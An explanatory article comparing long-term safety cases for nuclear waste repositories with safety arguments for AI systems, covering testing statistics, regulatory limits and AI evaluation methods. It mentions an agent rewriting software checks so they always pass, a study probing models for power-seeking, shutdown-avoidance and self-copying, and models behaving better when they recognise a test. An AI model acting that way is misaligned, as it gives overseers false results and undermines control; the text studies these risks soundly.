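# Long-horizon safety arguments for nuclear waste repositories and AI systems

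## Repositories, safety cases and the problem of untestable periods

A geological repository is a deep underground facility where a country leaves radioactive waste permanently, without relying on anyone to look after it later. Finland, Sweden and the United States have each worked on such facilities for decades. Before a government lets an operator bury the waste, the operator has to argue that people near the site will be safe for ten thousand to a million years, depending on the facility. No test can run that long, so engineers and geologists have had to work out how to argue responsibly about a period they cannot observe. The structured argument they produce is called a safety case. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now write safety cases too, and they face a related problem because they must decide whether to release a system before anyone can see how it behaves over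 its whole period of use.

In the nuclear case, the decision is due now because the waste already exists. The United States has accumulated more than 95,000 metric tons of it (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). Much of it sits at power plants, in pools of water or in casks of steel and concrete. Without a decision on a repository, the waste will stay there, and every later generation will have to guard the casks and replace them when they wear out. If a repository leaks, the leak may begin thousands of years after the engineers' last experiment. A test of whether a canister lasts a hundred thousand years would end far too late to inform the decision.

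More research reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. In *Humans and Ecosystems Over the Coming Millennia*, an overview of Swedish work on future landscapes, Kautsky, Lindborg and Valentin say it is obvious that nobody can ever fully describe or understand how a repository will develop over such periods. They consider managing uncertainty a central theme of any method for assessing safety.

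### How the hazard falls with time

Fresh reactor fuel is only weakly radioactive, but after a few years in a reactor it would give a fatal dose within minutes to an unshielded person standing next to it. This is because some of its uranium atoms have split into lighter radioactive atoms, known as fission products, while others have absorbed neutrons and turned into heavier elements such as plutonium.

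Each kind of radioactive atom decays at its own fixed rate. If its half-life is T, the fraction left after a time t is 2^(−t/T). Cesium-137, a fission product and one of the main sources of radiation in the first centuries, has a half-life of about 30 years, so roughly a thousandth of it remains after 300 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so more than 99 percent of it remains after 300 years and about 6 percent after 100,000 years. The hazard of the mixture therefore drops quickly while the short-lived atoms decay, then more and more slowly as the long-lived ones remain.

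When the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB) applied for a license, it compared the declining toxicity of spent fuel, meaning the harm it would do if people swallowed it, with that of the natural uranium ore used to make it. Each tonne of fuel takes about eight tonnes of natural uranium to make. According to SKB's *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011), the two toxicities become comparable after about 100,000 years. The fuel can still be harmful at that point, since uranium ore can also contaminate a well.

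SKB found that radiation reaching a person from outside the body, by contrast, weakens substantially within a few thousand years but then stays at levels that require shielding practically indefinitely. This is because spent fuel still consists mostly of uranium-238, which has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years and decays through a chain of other radioactive elements. Milling the ore removed most of those elements, but they build up again over hundreds of thousands of years.

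No physical threshold marks the date on which the waste stops mattering, so regulators have had to choose one. The figure of ten thousand years, which popular accounts often give for how long nuclear waste must stay buried, is mainly an American regulatory period adopted by the US Environmental Protection Agency. A court ruling later led to a period of a million years for Yucca Mountain, the planned repository in Nevada, according to Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking. The Swedish and Finnish assessments also run to a million years.

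### Three ways to bury waste

All repository designs combine several barriers, the parts that contain the waste or slow its release. Each barrier has one or more jobs, called safety functions. Where possible, engineers tie a safety function to a measurable limit, so they can tell whether the barrier would still perform that function under given conditions. Which barrier matters most depends heavily on the rock.

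Finland and Sweden use a design called KBS-3, which SKB first presented in 1983. The fuel is a ceramic that dissolves slowly in water. Workers will load it into a canister with a cast-iron insert for strength and an outer copper shell that resists corrosion. They will lower each canister into a hole in granite about 500 meters underground and pack bentonite around it. This clay swells when wet, closing the gaps through which water could otherwise flow past the copper. Sweden expects to fill about 6,000 canisters with 12,000 tonnes of fuel.

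The first safety function in KBS-3 is containment, which means the canister stays whole and nothing gets out. If a canister fails, the second function is retardation. The fuel, clay and rock slow down whatever escapes, so that much of it decays on the way. SKB requires the barriers to be passive, so they must work without human intervention or a supply of energy or material. It chose copper and bentonite partly because both occur in nature and are stable in the conditions at repository depth. It also chose a site with no valuable ores, to make it less likely that someone will drill there after people have forgotten the repository.

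The Swedish repository site is Forsmark, on the Baltic coast, where the bedrock is almost 1.9 billion years old. Groundwater at repository depth there contains no dissolved oxygen, which would otherwise attack the copper, and the fractures that carry water are on average more than 100 meters apart. Conditions at the surface are far less stable, and the repository's depth is meant to separate the waste from them. According to Kautsky and colleagues, Forsmark lay under some 150 meters of sea when the last ice sheet retreated about 10,800 years ago, and the first land emerged only around 500 BC. They expect about eight more cycles of ice ages and warm periods within the next million years.

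Finland's repository at Olkiluoto received its operating license in October 2026, but the operator, Posiva, cannot begin disposal until the regulator completes an inspection (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). In Sweden, SKB began construction at Forsmark in January 2025, and the government approved continuing the national research program in June 2026 (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar*, 2026).

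Yucca Mountain, a ridge of hardened volcanic ash in the Nevada desert, called for a different approach from KBS-3, whose copper canisters sit in rock full of water that carries almost no oxygen. The tunnels at Yucca Mountain would lie roughly 300 meters below the surface and about as far above the water table, in rock that is fairly dry but open to air. Copper would corrode too readily there, so the US Department of Energy planned to use packages with an outer layer of highly corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, with titanium shields over them to deflect dripping water. Safety would depend on how little water came down through the mountain and how slowly the metal corroded.

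The department never finished the repository. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is urging Congress to drop the site and work with willing states instead. In early December 2026, the department picked Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting agreements to host nuclear campuses, according to *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026).

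The third design is already in use. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, or WIPP, lies about 800 meters down in an ancient salt formation in southeastern New Mexico. It takes transuranic waste from the US nuclear weapons program, which consists of lab coats, gloves, tools and debris contaminated with elements heavier than uranium. It takes no spent fuel from power plants. The main barrier is the salt, which deforms slowly under the weight of the rock above (a process called creep) and eventually closes around the drums. The formation's survival is evidence that little fresh water has flowed through it, because flowing water would have dissolved the salt. The drums are for handling, and long-term safety does not depend on them. The plant has now received 15,000 shipments. On December 4, 2026, New Mexico moved to revoke WIPP's hazardous-waste permit in a dispute over drums still waiting at Los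 Alamos National Laboratory, but the plant will keep operating while the state drafts a new permit, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026).

A safety argument for one of these sites does not carry over to another. Evidence about copper in oxygen-free water has no bearing on a nickel alloy in damp air, and evidence about either metal does not apply to a repository in salt. International Atomic Energy Agency standards require each assessment to be specific to its site, on the ground that rock, unlike a machine, cannot be standardized.

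### What a safety case contains

The word "case" has its legal sense here, a body of argument that one party presents and another judges. *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), a Nuclear Energy Agency guide that drew on experts from several national programs, defines a safety case as a "formal compilation of evidence, analyses and arguments" in support of a claim that the repository will be safe. More generally, and for AI systems as well, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

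The guide divides the document into five parts. The first is the purpose and context, which is the decision the case is meant to inform. A case for exploring a site can use generic assumptions about the rock, but a case for building a repository needs detailed measurements. The second is the safety strategy, which covers how the developer manages the project, chooses a site and a design, and analyzes them.

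The third part is the assessment basis: a description of the site and the design, the scientific data, and the models and computer codes. The rest of the case depends on this material, so the developer has to defend its quality separately. The fourth part is the safety assessment, which estimates the radiation doses that could result in a range of possible futures. It also includes evidence that does not come from calculation, such as the condition of old metal objects found in similar ground. The last part draws everything together and ends with a statement of confidence for readers to judge. The statement explains why the developer thinks the repository can be safe, which questions remain open and how the developer intends to deal with them.

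The safety assessment is a mostly numerical analysis of how the system performs. The safety case contains the assessment and adds the reasons for believing it. People often confuse the two.

The safety case also has to establish less than a forecast would. The Nuclear Energy Agency asks for reasonable confidence that the possible developments of a good site and a good design stay within bounds, which does not require knowing what the Swedish coast will look like in 400,000 years. Much of repository design aims to make those bounds easier to defend. For the first few centuries or so after closure, for example, the waste is hot, and heat, water, mechanical stress and chemistry interact in ways that are hard to model. One answer is to build a canister that will certainly outlast this phase. With such a canister, the developer needs to know only the repository's state at the end of the phase,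 and most of the uncertainty about what happened during it no longer matters for safety.

Using several different kinds of barrier also helps, because if the copper fails earlier than SKB expects, the clay and rock still hold back most of the radioactive material. This works only to the extent that the barriers fail for different reasons. A single process that damaged both the copper and the clay would remove much of the benefit.

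Countries may monitor a closed repository, keep archives about it and put up markers to warn people off. Under the guide, however, the safety case cannot rely on these measures for more than a few centuries, because later societies may lose the interest or the ability to maintain them. After that, the repository has to remain safe without human attention.

Before closure, though, developers, regulators and operators can still reverse course. Developers write a new version of the safety case at each major decision, and a regulator who finds it unconvincing can ask for more research or require the developer to consider another design or site. In the extreme case, the operator can take the waste out again.

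### The AI version of the problem

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mainly from training on large amounts of data. Its developers do not write rules for each situation, so they cannot tell from the code what it will do and test it instead. These tests typically last hours or days, but after release many people use the model for months, on tasks the developers did not anticipate and alongside other software that keeps changing.

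The mismatch matters more as models work with less supervision. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It works by itself, taking an action, reading the result and deciding what to do next, sometimes for many hours. An early mistake can affect everything that follows, and a person may look only at the finished work.

One of the main worries about such systems is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a company might tell an agent to get a piece of software to pass its automatic checks, and the agent might rewrite the checks so that they always pass. The agent would have followed the instruction literally, but the company would be worse off. This differs from an ordinary error, such as a wrong sum, because the agent competently produces a result that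 nobody wanted. An agent's "aim" here means a steady tendency to bring about some outcome, whether or not the agent has desires or feelings.

Safety claims about repositories and AI models both have a horizon, which is the period or amount of use over which the claim should hold. A repository's horizon is too long to test. A developer could in principle test a model for six months, but the model will meet far more situations in use than any trial can contain. Some of those situations, such as ones involving next spring's software or a customer who has not signed up yet, do not exist when the developer decides whether to release the model. By the end of a six-month trial, the developer might well have a newer model to release instead, and the results would describe the old one.

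## What a record of successful tests can support

Suppose a developer runs an AI model on 10,000 test tasks and sees no failures. That record supports less than most people expect. How much it supports can be calculated with the same arithmetic used for a drug or a valve.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a single trial fails, and assume the trials are independent, so that one result has no influence on the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely, so statisticians conventionally rule out any p that gives the record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest p that remains is the 95 percent upper bound, and it satisfies

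(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works well when n is greater than about 30.

For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000. A model with that failure rate would fail about 300 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, possibly zero, but 10,000 runs are too few to distinguish these cases. The developer would need three million clean runs to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses.

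Drug researchers use the rule because a trial is often too small to reveal a rare side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. This also applies to AI tests, because a failure that nobody notices is recorded as a success. The bound can also make a side effect look more common than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can happen when companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to a side effect that appeared only after the drug went on sale.

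### Even odds of an equally long clean future

A bound on the failure rate is still not a forecast. To get the probability of a clean future, an assessor has to start from some belief about p before the tests, which statisticians call a prior. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The assessor then averages over all these values, giving more weight to those that would have made the clean record likely. The chance of m further successes after n successes is

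∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 10,000 clean runs, this gives a 99 percent chance that the next 100 are clean and a 91 percent chance for the next 1,000. For the next 10,000 it is 50 percent, and for the next million about 1 percent. Whatever the length of the record, it supports only about even odds of an equally long clean future.

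The case m = 1 goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it to the sunrise. If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the formula gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that it will rise tomorrow. It also gives only even odds that the sun will keep rising for the next 5,000 years, which is absurd. Laplace recognized that someone who understands why the sun rises has much better grounds for confidence than someone who has only counted sunrises.

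### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers ran into this limit when computers took over critical jobs in aircraft. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, recalled that requirements for failure probabilities below 10^−9 per hour had prompted their work on the subject. That requirement is less extreme than it looks, because at 10^−9 per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

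Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what it would take to show that a program meets such a requirement, using hours of operation instead of separate trials. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, an assessor with no prior knowledge should put the probability that it runs another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). To give the program even odds of running a billion hours without failure, the assessor must first see it run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

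An assessor with good reasons for optimism can start from a stronger prior, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that had run for 1,000 hours without failure and calculated the prior an assessor would need to give it a 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours. In their example, the assessor already had to put the chance at 46 percent, so the 1,000 hours raised it by four percentage points.

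Littlewood and Strigini also considered where a strong prior might come from, such as a company's record of success with its development method. If ten products out of ten have succeeded, Laplace's formula still gives the eleventh a one-in-twelve chance of failing. Even this estimate depends on the new product resembling the old ones, and there was no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are. Combining a good company record with a long test without failures helps, though they did not find the improvement dramatic.

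Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours recorded before the repair are weaker evidence of the system's reliability after it.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy should expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the expected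 wait is still 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

A popular way around the problem was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, which would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a century would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would conclude that the system was about a thousand times more reliable than it was. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program processed a million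 inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Repository designers make a similar assumption when they rely on copper, clay and rock to fail for different reasons.

Engineers responded partly by requiring less reliability from software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way. Under British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure, which is a feasible test. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the system needs.

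Later statistical work, known as conservative Bayesian inference, recovers some of the lost ground. The assessor states only the beliefs that the engineering evidence can justify, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the evidence justifies 90 percent confidence that a program contains no faults at all. If it does contain faults, let y be the chance that it would still have passed all n tests. The chance of n more clean runs is then

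(0.9 + 0.1y²)/(0.9 + 0.1y)

which never falls below 97 percent, whatever y is. Under the uniform prior it was about 50 percent. For an unlimited future, however, the guaranteed figure is only the original 90 percent, and no number of clean tests raises it. Over a long enough horizon, the confidence has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

### Speeding up the clock

Materials scientists can heat a sample to make it age faster. For a simple chemical reaction, the rate is proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the reaction's energy barrier, T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. With a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, heating the sample from 15 to 90 °C speeds up the reaction about 75 times, so twenty years in the laboratory represent 1,500 years at 15 °C. With a barrier of 100 kilojoules per mole, the same twenty years represent about 110,000 years. Even a modest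 error about the chemistry can therefore make the estimated lifetime very inaccurate.

Applying twenty years of data from unheated tests to 100,000 years is a 5,000-fold extrapolation. Suppose corrosion removes one micrometer of metal in the first twenty years. If the loss grows in proportion to time, it reaches five millimeters after 100,000 years. If the corrosion products form a film that slows further attack, the loss may grow with the square root of time and reach about 0.07 millimeters.

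Either forecast holds only if the same mechanism operates throughout. Heat can start a reaction that never happens at repository temperatures, and a process too slow to detect in twenty years can do most of the damage later. This is why the dispute over whether copper corrodes in oxygen-free water mattered so much for KBS-3, and more measurements of a known reaction would not have settled whether there was another one.

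Software has no general equivalent of heat for speeding up tests. As Littlewood and Strigini explain, programs fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so surviving a heavy load is poor evidence that a program will survive a light one. Some programs can instead be tested on inputs much faster than they would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough even for their one-in-a-billion requirement. But somebody also has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

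### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed or failed. A language model offers more information because its output is partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a dangerous one the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to forecast failures that had not yet appeared. For each test question, or query, they measured the probability that the model would produce a given bad output, which they call the elicitation probability.

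The few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities often account for most of the danger, so the researchers studied how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions such scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted this line and extended it to the larger number of queries expected in use.

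The main experiment tested two Claude models and their base models, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each query was designed to elicit instructions for making the substance. Samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across the experiment was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

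A second experiment tested behavior closer to misalignment. The researchers had a Claude model generate 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant. Under these instructions, they gave the same model multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior on open-ended tasks.

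This method does better than counting passes because near misses provide information about failures. But it again relies on extrapolation, since the straight line has to continue beyond the data, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query more efficiently and uses extreme value theory to forecast the highest risk in a larger set of queries, but it too assumes that future queries come from the same distribution.

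### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a widely quoted "time horizon" for each model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results for public models in November. A time horizon of ten hours, for example, could easily be misread as ten hours of reliable independent work.

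These hours are human working time, however. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person a full day may take an agent only a few hours.

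Even as a measure of difficulty, the time a task takes a person is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

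A 50 percent success rate is also far below what a safety claim needs. METR does not report a 99 percent time horizon because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes about 300 trials with no failures. The failures METR counts are also mostly failures to finish the task, and an agent can finish a difficult task but do something harmful along the way. A longer time horizon is therefore evidence that developers can hand over bigger tasks, but it gives no assurance about how the agent will behave while doing them.

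### What the calculations assume

The rule of three requires independent trials, but AI tests often repeat the same few tasks. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a task the agent always passes reveals almost nothing about the tasks it always fails. If a developer's 10,000 clean runs consist of 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, the relevant n for new tasks is closer to 100, and the upper bound on the share of new tasks the system would always fail is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

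Conditions also have to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. An AI agent's environment can change even during a single task, because the agent works with the results of its own earlier actions. Goal drift, in which an agent departs from its assigned goal over a long run, could therefore be absent from every short test. Running 10,000 copies for an hour provides the same evidence as running one copy for 10,000 hours only if the failure rate stays constant throughout the longer run.

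The calculations also assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A copper canister corrodes at the same rate whether or not engineers are monitoring it, but AI models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could pass three million trials and still fail often in ordinary use.

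## Stating the claim, the period and the standard of proof

Before an operator can show that a repository is safe, someone has to decide what the operator is promising, to whom and for how long. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the operator had succeeded. Governments mostly decide this through their regulators, and the operator then has to show that the repository meets the rule. Finland, Sweden and the United States all want people who live near a site long after closure to receive very little radiation from it, but their rules differ in what they measure and in how the test changes over time.

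Most of the rules use the sievert, a unit of radiation dose adjusted for how much harm each kind of radiation does to each organ. One sievert is a very large dose, so regulators work in thousandths (millisieverts) and millionths (microsieverts). The average American receives about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources, according to an estimate the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cites in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008).

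### Finland and Sweden

STUK's *Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, a 2018 guide from the Finnish nuclear regulator, sets a dose limit of 0.1 millisieverts a year for the average member of a self-sustaining family or small village near the site, with a small lake and a shallow well. Larger groups around a big lake or along the coast may receive at most 1 to 10 percent of that dose, depending on the group's size. These limits apply for as long as experts can assess people's exposure reliably enough, and for at least several thousand years.

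After that, Finland's regulator, STUK, caps the radioactivity that may reach the surface environment each year, with different caps for different kinds of atom. The yearly cap is 0.03 gigabecquerels for plutonium, 0.1 for iodine-129 and 100 for palladium-107. One gigabecquerel is a billion atomic decays per second. The operator divides each release by its cap, and the fractions must add up to less than one. For instance, yearly releases of 0.01 gigabecquerels of plutonium and 0.05 of iodine-129 give 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83, which passes.

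The operator can check a release against these caps without knowing who will live at Olkiluoto in 50,000 years or what they will eat. STUK still asks the operator to estimate doses for a hypothetical village in this later period, but the caps are the limits that apply.

Sweden's rule starts from harm. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2009) published the regulations that were in force when SKB applied for its license. They allow a representative person in the most exposed group an annual risk of harm of one in a million, where harm means cancer, fatal or not, and hereditary effects. Risk is the probability of receiving a dose multiplied by the harm the dose can be expected to do. For the harm, the authority uses a factor of 7.3 percent per sievert from the International Commission on Radiological Protection. If the person is certain to receive the dose, the largest one allowed is

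10^−6 per year ÷ 0.073 per sievert ≈ 1.4 × 10^−5 sieverts per year

or about 14 microsieverts a year. A one-in-ten chance of receiving 140 microsieverts counts as the same risk.

Much of the sevenfold gap between Sweden's 14 microsieverts and Finland's 100 arises because the figures apply to groups of different sizes. Where only a few people are exposed, such as a household drinking from a drilled well, the Swedish authority accepts a risk of one in 100,000, or about 140 microsieverts. Finland's 100 is also for a small group. For larger groups, the Finnish maximum is 1 to 10 microsieverts, which is below Sweden's 14.

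Multiplying harm by probability can hide a serious event inside an average. Suppose an earthquake breaks some canisters once every 100,000 years on average, and people nearby then receive 1 millisievert a year for a thousand years. In any year, there is about a 1 percent chance that such an earthquake happened within the previous thousand years. The average dose is therefore about 10 microsieverts a year, and the repository passes. But about ten of these earthquakes would happen in a million years, and the people living after each one would face roughly 70 times the permitted risk. In cases like this, the authority asks for a separate calculation of the risk to those people.

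The one-in-a-million limit stays the same throughout, but the authority applies it less strictly to later periods. For about the first thousand years, it considers a highly credible risk analysis possible and wants a detailed one. Up to about 100,000 years, roughly one glacial cycle, the operator still calculates the risk and compares it with the limit, but adds other indicators, such as whether the barriers still perform their functions. Beyond that, the authority considers a strict comparison "not meaningful". An operator whose calculated risk exceeds the limit has to explain why and describe possible improvements. The analysis continues only while it helps show how to improve the repository, and for no more than a million years.

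When the calculated risks are very uncertain, the authority also gives more weight to whether the operator used the best available technique. The promise gradually shifts from what will happen to people towards how well the operator did its work.

### The American limits

The EPA's main test for WIPP, the salt repository in New Mexico, is based on the total amount of radioactive material that escapes over 10,000 years. The agency's general disposal standards, known as part 191, set a release limit for each radioactive isotope. They combine these limits by expressing each release as a fraction of its limit and adding the fractions, much as Finland does. The chance of exceeding the combined limit must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that limit must be below 1 in 1,000. A repository with a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit and a 1-in-500 chance of exceeding ten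 times the limit would pass the first test but fail the second.

In 1992 Congress told the EPA to write a separate standard for Yucca Mountain that limited the dose to individuals and was "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The EPA's 2001 rule set a limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year for 10,000 years. It also required the Department of Energy to calculate and publish the highest dose after that period, but set no limit on that dose.

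The National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years or any other date. The committee judged that the site's geology would stay stable enough for scientists to assess most physical aspects of the repository for about a million years. The highest risks could well come after 10,000 years, and some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years. The committee therefore recommended applying the standard at the time of greatest risk, as long as that fell within the period of geological stability. Under a 10,000-year rule, an operator could comply just by using canisters that delayed the leak until year 11,000.

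The EPA kept the 10,000-year cutoff partly because it already used that period for other long-lived hazardous waste and many repository programs abroad used it too. It also doubted that models could give reliable enough results for much longer periods, and thought a shorter period would focus attention on things people can control, such as the design. The Department of Energy called a significantly longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". The committee itself had acknowledged that choosing a period involves policy questions it had not addressed.

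Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 the D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, struck down the cutoff. The judges accepted that the words "based upon and consistent with" left the EPA some freedom. But they said the agency had disregarded the academy's findings, rather than basing its rule on them, when it adopted a period the academy had expressly rejected.

The judges were enforcing a law that applied only to Yucca Mountain, and did not decide that 10,000 years is too short to be safe. They told the EPA that it could ask Congress for permission to depart from the academy's advice. They also said the case might have been very different if the agency had started from the academy's recommendation and adjusted it for policy reasons. The 10,000-year period still applied to WIPP and to the separate groundwater limits for Yucca Mountain.

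The EPA now needed a limit for the remaining 990,000 years. In 2005 it proposed 3.5 millisieverts a year, the estimated difference in natural background radiation between Colorado and Amargosa Valley, the farming community near the site. Under that limit, a future resident would receive no more radiation in total than people in some other parts of the country receive from nature today. After public comment, the EPA set the limit at 1 millisievert a year in 2008.

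It also changed how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would license the repository, was to judge the department's simulations. The EPA had proposed using the median result for the period after 10,000 years, because a few extreme simulations can dominate the mean. The final rule uses the mean throughout. If 95 out of 100 simulations give 0.1 millisieverts and the other five give 30, the mean is about 1.6 and the repository would fail, although it would pass on the median of 0.1.

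The probability threshold for leaving out unlikely events stayed the same when the period grew. According to eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, the online text of the current rule, the department leaves out events with less than a 1-in-100-million chance of happening per year. An event at that threshold has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening within 10,000 years, but a 1-in-100 chance within a million years.

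| Repository | What the rule limits | Limit | Period after closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto | Dose to a member of the most exposed family or village | 0.1 millisieverts a year | At least several thousand years |
| Olkiluoto | Radioactivity reaching the surface environment | Yearly caps for different kinds of atom | Later periods |
| Forsmark | Risk to a person in the most exposed group | One in a million a year, or about 0.014 millisieverts | Compared with the limit to about 100,000 years, then illustrative, to a million at most |
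| WIPP | Total release | Less than a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding the limit, and less than 1 in 1,000 of exceeding ten times the limit | 10,000 years |
| Yucca Mountain | Dose to a hypothetical local resident | 0.15 millisieverts a year, then 1 millisievert | First 10,000 years, then up to a million |

### What counts as proof

At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy has to show a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet these limits. This means that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must be satisfied, based on the full record, that it will comply. The regulations require less than absolute proof, on the ground that absolute proof is impossible over such periods, and they allow for uncertainty that grows with time.

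Under the definition, the department also may not leave out an important factor just because it is hard to quantify. Its calculations should cover the full range of reasonable values, not only the most extreme, so an opponent cannot defeat the application merely by assuming the worst imaginable value for every factor.

Reasonable expectation is a judgment about a body of evidence. It has no percentage attached, unlike the 95 percent upper bound in the rule of three, which anyone can calculate from a count of trials. Two competent reviewers could read the same record and disagree about whether it meets the standard. This vagueness is hard to avoid because the evidence includes measurements, models and expert opinion, which do not share a common scale.

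Finland sets a stricter standard of proof. STUK's *Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority Regulation on the Safety of Disposal* (2018) requires an operator's analyses to show "with high certainty" that a facility meets the requirements. STUK's guide adds that the true doses should, with a high degree of certainty, be lower than the calculated ones. A Finnish operator therefore chooses cautious inputs that tend to overstate the dose, whereas the American test uses the mean dose over a range of reasonable inputs. As a result, Finland's limit of 0.1 millisieverts is stricter, compared with the first American limit of 0.15, than the difference between the two numbers suggests.

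### Standing in for future people

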